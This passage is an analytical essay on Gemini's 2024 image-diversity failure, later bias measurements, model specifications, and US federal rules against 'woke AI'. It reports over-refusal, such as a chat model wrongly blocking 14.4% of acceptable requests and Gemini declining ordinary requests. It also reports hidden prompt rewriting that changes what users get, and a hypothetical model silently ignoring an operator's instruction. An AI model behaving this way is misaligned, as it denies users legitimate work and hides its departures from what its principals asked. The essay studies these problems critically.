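| Prompts that gave only one band of skin tones | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| Prompts that gave only one age group | 36.2% | 25.9% |

A second team at Google, separate from the developers, generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and found the same pattern. The share of people with the lightest skin tones fell from 71% to 59%, and the share of feminine-looking people rose from 30% to 36%.

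Imagen 2 drew mostly light-skinned people when Google tested it by itself. Inside Gemini, the same model had produced some sets of images with hardly any white people. Google may not have tested the exact version that Gemini used in February, and skin tone isn't race, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless something in the Gemini app was altering the requests. This supports Raghavan's remark that the app was separate from the underlying models, and it makes the image model an unlikely cause of the failure.

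The biggest improvement was in variety within a single request. The share of prompts that produced people of only one gender fell from half to less than a sixth, while the overall share of masculine-looking people fell by less than five points. A model can average two thirds men by drawing only men for two thirds of its prompts and only women for the rest, or by drawing a mixture for every prompt. Imagen 3 moved towards the mixture, which is closer to what Raghavan had said Google wanted for pictures of people walking dogs.

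Google also stated its aim more carefully than before. It wanted a variety of outputs "within the requirements of a user prompt", which puts the request ahead of variety. Its testers looked for outputs that didn't match a demographic term in the prompt, including when the prompt only named a group whose demographics were set by history or culture, the kind of request that had gone wrong in February. Google reported that the model "matched user expected behavior" but gave no numbers, so an outsider can't tell how hard the test was.

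Outside testing gives some evidence that the repair worked. Friedrich and colleagues found that Imagen 3 rarely added people who didn't belong. They mistakenly attribute the February 2024 images of soldiers and Vikings to Imagen 3, but Gemini was using Imagen 2 at the time, so their result describes the system after the repair.

### Nano Banana

Google's next image models, nicknamed Nano Banana, are versions of Gemini that produce pictures themselves, so a language model no longer has to write a description for a separate image model. The first model dates from August 2025, Nano Banana Pro from November 2025 and Nano Banana 2 from February 26, 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). A cheaper version followed in June (Wheatley, 2026, *Google's Gemini Omni Flash and Nano Banana 2 Lite*).

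Google now advertises its image models' historical accuracy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) recommends Nano Banana Pro for uses ranging from complex infographics to "historically accurate scenes," and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) repeats the phrase for that model's successor. Both documents also list factuality among the models' remaining weaknesses. Neither gives figures on the race or gender of the people the models draw, although Google had published two sets of such figures for Imagen 3.

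Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave the first Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts that said nothing about the person: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic". Each model made 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200. A face classifier labelled 95.9% of the people in Nano Banana's 1,600 pictures white and none Black or Asian. It labelled 93.7% of them women, and 99% for the prompt "a person". For GPT Image 1.5, it labelled 96.9% of the people white, but 70.6% men.

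The classifier may have overstated the share of white people. Balestrio also measured skin colour directly, and Nano Banana's pictures of "a person" averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale, about the middle, so the classifier probably labelled some medium-toned faces "white". Even so, the generator produced no recognisably Black or Asian person in 1,600 attempts, far short of the range of people Google said in 2024 it wanted for such requests.

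Balestrio suggests that the surplus of women may be an over-correction from a deliberate attempt to offset the usual male bias. This is not an especially good guess, because an instruction to vary gender should produce a mixture of men and women, and a company trying to diversify its pictures would probably have started with race. He also used both models through developer interfaces, so his figures may not describe what chatbot users see.

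In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Nano Banana Pro, when asked for a volunteer helping children in Africa, almost always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children. Critics called these "white saviour" pictures. The request didn't specify the volunteer's race, and many people who volunteer in African countries are African, so the volunteer's race should have varied between pictures. The model instead repeated a stereotype common in charity photographs.

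The documented errors of Google's newer models mostly run in the opposite direction from those of February 2024 and are much harder to notice. A single picture of a white volunteer is plausible, unlike one of a Black soldier in a German uniform of 1943, so the problem shows up only when someone requests many pictures and counts who appears in them.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured both kinds of error when it replaced DALL·E 3 with an image generator built into GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives results for prompts such as "a doctor", each repeated 20 times. The last row of this table comes from a separate test.

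| Pictures of one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Expected attributes where the subject settles them | 92% | 97% |

Pictures of groups were more varied. Women made up 44% of the people GPT-4o drew in them, and every group prompt produced both genders and more than one race across its 20 repetitions.

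For single people, the new generator was still quite rigid about gender. OpenAI reported an entropy of 0.27, a measure of how evenly a set of pictures is divided, where 0 means that everyone is in one class and 1 means an even split. For two classes with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the usual formula is:

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

If every prompt had produced the overall mix of 79% men and 21% women, H would be 0.74. The reported figure is much lower because OpenAI calculated it within prompts, and more than half of the prompts produced only one gender in 20 attempts. A user who repeatedly asked for a doctor might well have seen only men.

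The separate test covered what OpenAI called "ahistorical and unrealistic bias". It used prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which OpenAI thought every picture should show the same race or gender. DALL·E 3's pictures failed to do so 8% of the time and GPT-4o's 3%. OpenAI considered the test saturated, meaning too easy to reveal further progress. It was easier than the UCLA experiment, which included obscure events and groups of mixed race, and on which DALL·E 3 did much worse.

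OpenAI also ranked the considerations. If a user specifies someone's race, the model should comply even if that makes the picture historically false. If the user doesn't, but the subject has an established racial make-up, the model should follow that. Otherwise, it should show a relevant range of people. This is nearly the rule Raghavan described after Gemini's failure, and OpenAI had a test to go with it.

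In the same document, OpenAI compares its filters alone with a system in which the chat model could also refuse requests. On difficult prompts from human testers, the full system wrongly blocked 14.4% of acceptable requests, compared with 5.9% for the filters alone. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the figures were 0.7% and 0.4%. The chat model caught some unsafe requests that the filters missed, but it also caused much of the over-refusal, as Gemini's chat model probably did.

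### Hidden rewriting since 2024

OpenAI's system cards for its 2026 image models, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, mainly cover blocking forbidden pictures and give no figures on race, gender or historical accuracy. An outsider therefore can't check whether the gains of 2025 lasted.

The cards also don't mention diversity words. DALL·E 3's figures suggest that such words had already lost most of their effect by March 2025. For that comparison, OpenAI ran DALL·E 3 through a chat model, as it had in 2023 when it instructed ChatGPT to describe more diverse people. Even so, 90% of the people were white. Either OpenAI had weakened the instruction or the instruction had never worked very well. For GPT-4o, the company instead planned to put more diverse examples into later training, which would leave users no hidden text to extract.

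Image systems still rewrite prompts in other ways. OpenAI's Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a "well-researched" picture. OpenAI also trained this mode to turn unacceptable requests into acceptable ones, so a user may again get a picture of something other than what they typed, this time for safety reasons. On prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 22.0% of the standard mode's pictures broke the rules before the final checks, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode.

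Even a rewriting instruction that has nothing to do with race or gender can affect who appears in an image. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available image generators, four of which use a language model to interpret the prompt. Across 1,024 prompts, mostly about occupations, those four produced a more lopsided mix of people than the others. When the researchers removed the built-in system prompts, the language model's representation of a request such as "a botanist" was less strongly associated with one gender, and decoding it back into words gave fewer gendered words. When the decoded text described a kind of person, the picture often matched.

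Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, has the language model identify stereotypes each request might trigger and write a new system prompt to avoid them. This made the pictures more varied and barely changed the score for following prompts, which fell from 0.877 to 0.874 for one generator. But FairPro keeps whatever attributes the user has stated and diversifies the rest. OpenAI set the same condition in 2022, and it fails when a user asks for a German soldier from 1943 without stating a race. Park and colleagues also scored pictures by how far they departed from an even spread, so a racially mixed German platoon of 1943 would count as an improvement. A language model writing a new prompt for that request might avoid the problem, but their test gave no credit for this.

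### Knowing when groups differ

A model can apply a diversity instruction sensibly only if it can tell when a difference between groups matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues at Stanford tested language models for this ability in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). They object to the usual approach to fairness in AI, which treats any difference in how a model handles two groups as a fault. They point out that the draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is wrong.

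They distinguish three kinds of test. The answers to a descriptive test depend on facts, as with the draft, while those to a normative test depend on values. In one of their normative examples, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist, so a model might reasonably treat the two insults differently. A correlation-based test measures only whether a model associates a group with a trait, not whether the association is true or whether acting on it would be wrong.

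Wang and colleagues built a set of 16,000 questions across eight scenarios and tested ten models on it. They found that awareness of differences is a separate ability from the kinds of fairness researchers usually measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias may weaken that awareness.

That could happen, for example, on a test of 100 questions where the groups really differ in 50 and don't in the other 50. If a developer trains a model to treat everybody alike and it answers "no difference" every time, it gets every question about a real difference wrong and the rest right. It would still get a perfect score on a conventional fairness test, which contains only questions where the groups don't differ. More training of the same sort can't help, because the model is already doing what the training rewards.

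Gemini's February pictures look like this failure in another medium. The distinction between facts and values also helps with the disputed cases. The race of German soldiers in 1943 is a question of fact, but who should appear when someone asks for "an American woman" is partly a question of values, which historical knowledge alone can't settle.

### Exceptions and facts

The simplest way for a developer to fix a flawed instruction is to add an exception, such as "don't vary race when the subject is historical". Anyone can read the new sentence, and a tester can check whether the model obeys it. But exceptions need further exceptions. A picture of the constitutional convention should show the American founders as white, but a picture of the musical *Hamilton* should show the mostly nonwhite cast that plays them. A street in nineteenth-century Rio de Janeiro is also a historical subject, but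 a picture of it should include people of several races. Like the original instruction, each repair handles only the cases its author thought of.

Another way is to leave the instruction alone and supply the facts. The UCLA researchers did this with passages from Wikipedia, and companies have since built search into their image generators for more general reasons. Google DeepMind's tests of Nano Banana 2 suggest that search helps when a picture depends on facts that can be looked up. In side-by-side comparisons of infographics for factual accuracy, the model scored 1,114 with search and extra reasoning and 1,074 without. On the Elo scale used here, which comes from chess, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the time. When people judged their overall preference for ordinary pictures, the lead was only 6 points, within the margin of error.

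Supplying facts also makes the image model's task easier. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that generators did better when a word stated a trait outright, as "firewoman" does, than when they had to infer the trait, as with "pope". A rewriter that has looked up the popes can add "a man" to the prompt.

But facts alone don't determine whether the history or the diversity instruction should take priority. In the UCLA experiment, the model sometimes followed the instruction even when it had the history right.

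### Reading an instruction for its purpose

The remaining option is to have the model apply an instruction according to its purpose. A prompt-rewriting model told to vary people's race could infer that its developer wants a worldwide audience to feel included. Because a racially mixed Wehrmacht doesn't serve that aim, the model could leave race out of a prompt for a Wehrmacht soldier without anyone having to write an exception.

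OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, both rely on this to some extent in the documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then users'. Within that order, the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, considering the context and what its writer was probably trying to achieve.

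Anthropic relies more on judgement. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to setting strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does set. It argues that rules fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly where they don't serve their goal. It wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to argue a model out of, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions where an error could be catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons.

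The approach in these documents would probably have prevented the worst of Gemini's pictures if it had been applied to a diversity instruction, because those pictures conflict with almost any plausible purpose for such an instruction. However, neither company wrote the documents mainly to address the race of people in pictures.

Less extreme requests are harder, because a diversity instruction can have several purposes that lead to different pictures. Asked for "a chief executive in 1985", the model should vary the person if the developer wants to avoid repeating stereotypes, but should mostly draw white men if the developer wants variety only where the facts leave room for it. With a literal rule, the model would at least treat the request the same way each time. If it has to infer the purpose, it may do so differently from one user to the next, and the developer may not find out.

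The model may also correct something that wasn't a mistake. A publisher of children's books might ask for a mixed cast in every historical scene, much as theatres cast plays without regard to race. A model that acts confidently on its own interpretation of diversity instructions could treat this one as excessive and ignore it without telling the publisher. Anthropic reduces this risk by having Claude follow unusual instructions from businesses when there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. But a model that followed the publisher's instruction on that basis might also have followed Google's and drawn the racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers.

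Giving a model discretion to interpret its instructions also makes faults harder to find in advance. The instructions alone no longer determine the model's behaviour, so a reviewer has to test the model as well as read them.

### Looking for gaps in a specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do such testing on a large scale. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another, gave them to twelve leading language models, and looked for those on which the models disagreed. The idea is that a clear specification should lead to similar answers, so disagreement may mean the text is unclear.

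In scenarios where models disagreed strongly, they violated their specification 5 to 13 times as often as elsewhere. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, wording that models interpreted in different ways, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one. Each company's models also consistently favoured certain values, and these differed between companies even where their training aims were similar. The result therefore depends on which company trained the model when a specification leaves a decision to the model's judgement.

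Even if violations are 5 to 13 times as common in high-disagreement scenarios as in ordinary ones, developers still have to check which scenarios contain them. If models violated the specification in 2% of ordinary scenarios, for example, they would do so in 10% to 26% of the high-disagreement ones, and most of those would contain no violation. The researchers recommend that developers start with these scenarios when they revise a specification.

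The method would have helped Google most if the diversity instruction had been vague. Asked for a German soldier of 1943, some models would have put variety first and others accuracy, and their disagreement would have revealed the gap in the instruction. If the instruction had clearly required variety in every picture, all twelve models would have followed it and drawn much the same soldiers, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. Finding that kind of fault requires a test with a right answer decided beforehand, like OpenAI's prompts about the founding fathers.

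## Whether Gemini did what Google wanted

A test like OpenAI's requires a company to have already decided what the right picture is. Several critics thought Gemini had drawn more or less what Google wanted. They rejected the natural assumption that Google had decided on a different picture of a German soldier of 1943, or would have if asked. If they were right, there was no gap between the ideal specification and the design specification, and so no specification failure.

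### The case that there was no gap

Former employees made this case in the most detail. Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed several of them for *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, an article in The Free Press. The former employees blamed a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of good products, and said that engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019, said he was "not shocked at all" by the pictures. A former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it". *Former Google Insiders*, an article on the conservative site Hot Air, concluded from these interviews that Gemini "didn't malfunction at all".

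Much of this testimony is about hiring. Maguire worked on investments and left well before Gemini existed, and Google Ventures called his claims about his time there "baseless and factually inaccurate". Mike Wacker, the former engineer interviewed in Fox Business' *Google's 'echo chamber' workplace clouding its impartiality*, left in 2019, also before Gemini existed. The Google Brain researcher worked closer to the subject, but the remark is true of any trained model. Amazon's résumé tool also reflected human decisions, yet it marked down captains of women's chess clubs without anyone at Amazon having decided that it should.

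Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, changed his mind about Google's motive within days. At first he thought the company was timid and had overcorrected for fear of bad press. Then users posted Gemini's text answers. It wouldn't write a brief in favor of fossil fuels or help sell a goldfish, and it gave no clear answer on whether Hitler had done more harm than the repeal of net neutrality. Thompson reasoned that a timid company would avoid such opinions. He came to think that years of dominance in search had persuaded people at Google that they had an obligation to tell users what to believe.

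The text answers suggest a general slant, which a missing exception for history wouldn't explain. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.* (The New York Times, 2024) called "woke A.I." a technical description rather than an insult. But training data or the people who rate answers can produce a slant that nobody intended. In March 2024, Sergey Brin told entrepreneurs that Google hadn't fully understood why Gemini leaned left and that this was "not our intention".

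Thompson's theory also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. He took from the organisational scholar Edgar Schein the idea that a culture consists largely of assumptions that its members no longer notice or debate. His example was Microsoft, whose staff held a mock funeral for the iPhone when they finished Windows Phone 7. Nobody at Microsoft wanted Windows Phone to fail, but they couldn't see that it would. If Google's culture worked the same way, that would explain why nobody noticed the missing exception, but it would also mean that Gemini didn't do what Google wanted.

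Thompson quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". Google could still have given an instruction whose results it didn't want. Silver's next point, that drawing groups such as Vikings or hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case", is harder to answer. If he was right, somebody at Google had probably seen such pictures before launch, or could have with very little effort.

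The critics' most concrete evidence comes from Solana's Pirate Wires account, in which a person close to Gemini's image safety system said that "we spend probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity. This is one anonymous estimate in a hostile article, and it isn't clear whether "we" meant everyone working on Gemini's pictures or a single team. Even if the estimate is accurate, it shows only that Google wanted diversity very much, which Google hasn't denied, not that it wanted diversity in pictures of 1943.

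### Google's denial

Raghavan, the senior vice president who explained the failure, wrote, "This wasn't what we intended," and added that Google had not wanted inaccurate pictures of history or of anything else. Google would probably have said this whether or not it was true, so the denial alone is weak evidence of what the company intended.

The quick pause and the commercial harm are also weaker evidence than they look. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the Monday after the pause and were down 8% a week later, according to Infonomena's *Google's Woke A.I. Fiasco Exposes Deeper Infowarp*. But evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first:

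*new odds = old odds × P(evidence | pictures unwanted) / P(evidence | pictures wanted)*

The pause shows that Google didn't want the scandal, but it is very weak evidence about whether Google wanted the pictures. A company that wanted them and misjudged the public would also have lost money and switched the feature off about as fast.

The soldier pictures themselves are much better evidence of a gap between what Google wanted and what Gemini produced. It is hard to think of any ideology that Black and Asian Nazis would serve, and someone committed to DEI has a particular reason to object to the pictures, since they show people in the uniform of a regime that despised them. Solana's own sources told him that the Gemini team had come to see these pictures as the real failure because they offended people of colour. The executives, the team and the public all seem to have rejected them, so a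 gap is close to certain here.

The argument doesn't apply to every historical picture. Someone could sincerely want to see American founders of several races, and according to Solana, the absence of white people from other pictures bothered the team much less. Solana has a strong motive to say this, but if he is right, the team may have been fairly content with pictures that Raghavan publicly called wrong.

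### The team, the company and the users

"What Google wanted" therefore covers at least two parties, and users are a third.

| Request | The team, according to Solana | Google, according to Raghavan | Users who complained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | A range of people | A range of people | No common view |
| The American founders | Less troubled by a range | Accuracy | Accuracy |
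| A German soldier in 1943 | No range | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| A white couple | Not reported | A white couple | A white couple |

The evidence for the middle columns is weak. Solana reported the team's view second-hand, and Raghavan stated the company's view only after the outcry. The users in the last column are also self-selected, because people who liked the pictures or didn't care had little reason to post about them.

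The serious disagreement about Google's intent is in the row for the founders. Solana's sources described a company where such disagreement could easily go unnoticed. They said the Responsible AI team championed the diversity system, the Trust and Safety team was more pragmatic, and thousands of people worked on separate pieces, rarely together. Nobody he spoke to could name a person responsible for the failure. Google as a company may have had no position on how Gemini should depict the founders until an executive had to comment publicly.

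People can also want a rule without wanting everything that follows from it. A library director who bans food wouldn't want a librarian to confiscate a diabetic's glucose tablets. Google plainly wanted its pictures of people to be diverse, but whether this was a specification failure depends on whether the people in charge would have approved the pictures of the founders and the soldiers if they had seen them before launch.

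### A failure of process

A third account, which Margaret Mitchell set out in a 2024 essay for TIME, is that nobody checked. Mitchell founded and co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her. In her view, developers should start by listing how people will foreseeably use or misuse a system, then decide what it should do in each case. For Gemini, this would have meant working out whether a user wanted a historical picture or a diverse one, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. She thought Google had taken a "one size fits all" approach instead.

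Mitchell credited the developers with foreseeing that an image generator would show too many white people in neutral or positive roles, and thought they had probably built a component to show darker skin. She suggested that they missed the problem with historical requests because it hadn't yet embarrassed Google. Bias towards white people was a more obvious public relations danger, since the company was already notorious for the "Gorilla Incident", in which its photo app labelled Black people as gorillas.

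Mitchell also suggested, calling it a guess, that the people best at foreseeing uses had too little power. She isn't a neutral witness either, because her essay defends her profession against the charge that AI ethics caused the failure, and she was in a public dispute with Google over her dismissal.

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, blamed a rushed release. Her explanation fits Brin's admission about testing and Dave Willner's guess that Google's staff had too little time. The Australian Academy of the Humanities essay *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* offers a reason for the crude method: companies often find it impractical to retrain a model on better data, so they rely on technical fixes that are "extremely brittle".

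Unlike the critics' theory of a culture peculiar to Google, the process account can explain why Adobe's Firefly made the same mistakes, because Adobe could also have used a popular shortcut and tested it too little.

Solana's report that the Gemini team was warned about "overdiversification" before launch is the hardest claim to reconcile with the view that Google didn't want the failure. If the report is true, Google may still not have wanted the defect, since companies do ship products with known defects when a deadline is close or the defect looks minor. But shipping a known defect is closer to wanting it than overlooking it would be, and the warning matters more to the dispute over intent than anything the former employees said about hiring.

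### Executive Order 14319

The pictures immediately became a partisan issue. Platformer reported that House Republicans shared a newspaper cover about them with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Seventeen months later, the US government adopted an interpretation close to the critics'.

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which concerns the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), doesn't name Gemini or Google, but it clearly describes Gemini. "One major AI model", Trump wrote, had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because it "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy".

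The next example in Trump's order is "another AI model" that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. This closely matches Fox's February 2024 test of Gemini, so the order may well cite Gemini twice.

The order treats the pictures as what a developer intended. Trump wrote that DEI displaces truth "in favor of preferred outcomes", and didn't raise the possibility of a mistake. He cited no document, study or witness for the claim about training. Presidents don't have to prove the statements of purpose in their orders, but this statement isn't independent evidence of what Google intended.

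The phrase "at the cost of accuracy" correctly describes the effect, and the UCLA researchers later measured a similar effect in other generators. "Trained" is possible for the rewriter, though probably not for the image model. "Prioritize" is doubtful because it implies that someone compared diversity with accuracy and put diversity first.

The pictures can't establish that. Imagine a system that scores each possible set of pictures for diversity, *D*, and accuracy, *A*, and returns the set with the highest total:

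*score = aD + bA*

For the 1943 soldier, let a racially mixed set have *D* = 1 and *A* = 0, and an accurate set *D* = 0 and *A* = 1. The system returns the mixed set whenever *a* is greater than *b*. It would therefore return the mixed set both for a developer who considered accuracy but ranked it second, who might choose *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and for one who never thought about accuracy and left *b* at 0.

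The developer who forgot accuracy would have a reason to add it as soon as somebody pointed out the omission, while the other would have to be pressured. Google's decision to put the user's request ahead of variety in Imagen 3 fits Google having forgotten accuracy. It also fits Google having changed its priorities after a public humiliation, so it is only modest evidence against Trump's version.

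The order allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". This principle also bars developers from "intentionally encod[ing] partisan or ideological judgments" in the model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

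Images of racially mixed German soldiers would violate the order's first principle whatever Google had intended. The ban on encoding judgments does depend on intent, but vendors can comply with it by disclosing a system prompt or specification. Google could therefore have met that requirement by publishing its diversity instruction, even if Gemini still produced the same images.

The order's scope is also oddly mismatched with its main example. The order defines a language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", so the rules don't directly cover a standalone image generator. They would cover a chatbot like Gemini, and arguably the rewriter behind it.

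### From the order to the contracts

The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It repeated the principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI". Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts for language models and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. For image generators, they have to use the guidance only "where practicable". The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

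Vought set two levels of disclosure. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, resources for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters, training that affects factual accuracy, and bias test results. One test he suggested uses pairs of matching prompts on political topics. Users had made similar comparisons when they asked Gemini for a white couple and then a Black one.

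The basic documents would probably not have exposed Gemini's fault. The second level might have, if the fault was in a system prompt that a buyer could read. If Google had taught the rewriter through examples, as Solana's sources claimed, the running system may have contained no such text. The buyer would then have had to ask specifically about the rewriter's training or test the system by requesting a picture of a Viking.

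Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She also said that the government was expanding its use of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after a coalition that included her organisation had complained about the chatbot's talk of "white genocide" in South Africa and its Holocaust denial talking points. If her account is right, agencies were applying the neutrality principle unevenly.

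The rules weakened when officials turned them into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, published drafts that many suppliers disliked. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports one trade group's argument that contractors running someone else's model generally can't guarantee that it is neutral. The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The order had asked for "historical accuracy", but the clause omits "historical",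 the word that most clearly recalled Gemini's pictures.

In its AI contract clause, the GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. The clause is still provisional because formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

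The order remains in force, and other departments have stayed closer to it. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates for both principles and told them compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The pressure may also be spreading beyond government purchases. In the order, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private companies' models work. But by August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was threatening to punish companies for "woke AI", according to *Trump’s FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for “Woke AI”* (Ludwig, 2026), in the left-wing outlet Truthout.

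### If the critics are right

Suppose that the critics and the order are right, and that the people in charge at Google would have looked at the founders and the Vikings before launch and approved them. The ideal, design and revealed specifications would then all agree. Gemini would have been aligned with its maker and at odds with its users, and there would have been no specification failure, however bad the pictures were. (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was misalignment either way.)

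A shop's chatbot that steers customers towards the shop's own brand does what the shop wants, and a customer who notices has a complaint about the shop. Similarly, if Google wanted the pictures Gemini made, the users' complaint was about Google's aims and about Google hiding the instruction that served those aims.

The remedies would be different too. More testing wouldn't have helped, because Google would have looked at the pictures and approved them. Thompson wanted new management at Google and an open market of alternative models, including open source ones, for everyone who disagreed with Google. His proposals make more sense on this reading, and so does disclosure, which tells users what the developer is trying to do. Disclosure works much less well against a mistake, because a developer can't disclose a judgment it doesn't know its system is making.

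The critics could also be right that Gemini did what the team that built it wanted, even if it was misaligned with the executives who answered for it. Whether this counts as a specification failure depends on who "the developer" is. The ordinary view is that a company's official position defines what the developer wants. On that view, this would be a specification failure, but the departure from Google's position would have been partly deliberate.

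If a vendor changes its model to satisfy federal buyers' idea of neutrality, it aligns the model with a third party. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned Will that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the GSA's reduced wording broadly. A user who dislikes the result would then be in the same position as Gemini's critics in 2024.

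The critics' description is correct for one part of the episode. When a user asked for "an American woman" or someone walking a dog, Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people, built a system to do that, and defended the aim after the failure. Some users wanted something else, and an exception for historical prompts wouldn't have changed that.

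## Whether it was a malfunction

Hardly anyone at Google can have wanted Gemini to draw a racially mixed German army, so the soldier pictures departed from the company's purpose. But Gemini may still have worked as designed. Imagen 2 drew what its prompt described, and the prompt rewriter probably varied the soldiers' race because Google had built it to vary race. Whether Gemini malfunctioned therefore depends on whether it is judged by its purpose or its design. Computer scientists, philosophers, car engineers and lawyers have had to choose between these standards for other products, and they haven't all chosen the same one.

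### Fault, error and failure

Computer scientists who study reliability have tended to judge by purpose. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out definitions that go back to a committee formed in 1980. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and its functional specification is a description of that function. Service is correct when it carries out the function, and a failure is an event in which the service departs from that. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error:

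*fault → error → failure*

A fault can stay dormant for a long time before some input activates it.

In Gemini's case, the fault was the missing exception for subjects whose context settles their race. It stayed dormant when users asked for someone walking a dog. A request for a German soldier in 1943 activated it, and the rewriter produced the error, a prompt something like "an Asian woman serving as a German soldier in 1943". The user couldn't see this prompt, and it would not have led to a failure if a safety check had happened to block it. The failure occurred when the picture reached the user.

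The same terms apply to components, because one component can be another's user. Imagen 2's user was the rewriter, which sent it a prompt for an Asian woman in German uniform. Imagen 2 generated that image, so it didn't fail, although Gemini did.

Gemini failed by these definitions even if the rewriter followed its instructions perfectly. A service can comply with its specification and still fail if the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, which can be an omission, and add that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened.

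Their classification of faults also helps with the dispute over what Google knew. If nobody had thought of historical subjects, the fault was a mistake, something the developers didn't realise they were doing. If the team launched despite a warning, as Solana's sources claimed, it was a bad decision. Avižienis and colleagues class bad decisions as deliberate but not malicious, and say that those made during development generally come from trade-offs, for example to save money. They also distinguish accidents from incompetence, which can extend to a whole organisation, and think a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide between the two.

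Judging by the intended function is difficult because, unlike a written specification, that function exists only in people's heads, and they may revise it when they see the results. A company that regretted a product could always say that its specification had misdescribed what it wanted. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

This objection is weak for the soldier, because it is hard to find anyone who wanted that picture before or after the launch. It is much stronger for the American founders, where the team and the company may have disagreed. The definitions also don't settle whose intention counts. A system's function is what it "is intended to do", but they don't specify by whom, and a result that users find unacceptable can also reveal a specification fault. If Google had wanted racially varied founders and its users hadn't, the definitions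 would support calling the result a malfunction or denying that it was one.

Entropic Thoughts, an engineer's blog, rejects this use of the word "failure". It argues that hardware can fail, but software is pure design, and "a design can contain errors, but it cannot fail". On this view, a component fails when it stops doing what its designers wanted. Gemini did not change between drawing the dog walker and drawing the soldier, so by this definition it did not fail. The blog insists on the distinction because engineers who look for a failed part will overlook accidents in which no part failed.

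### A program that adds instead of multiplying

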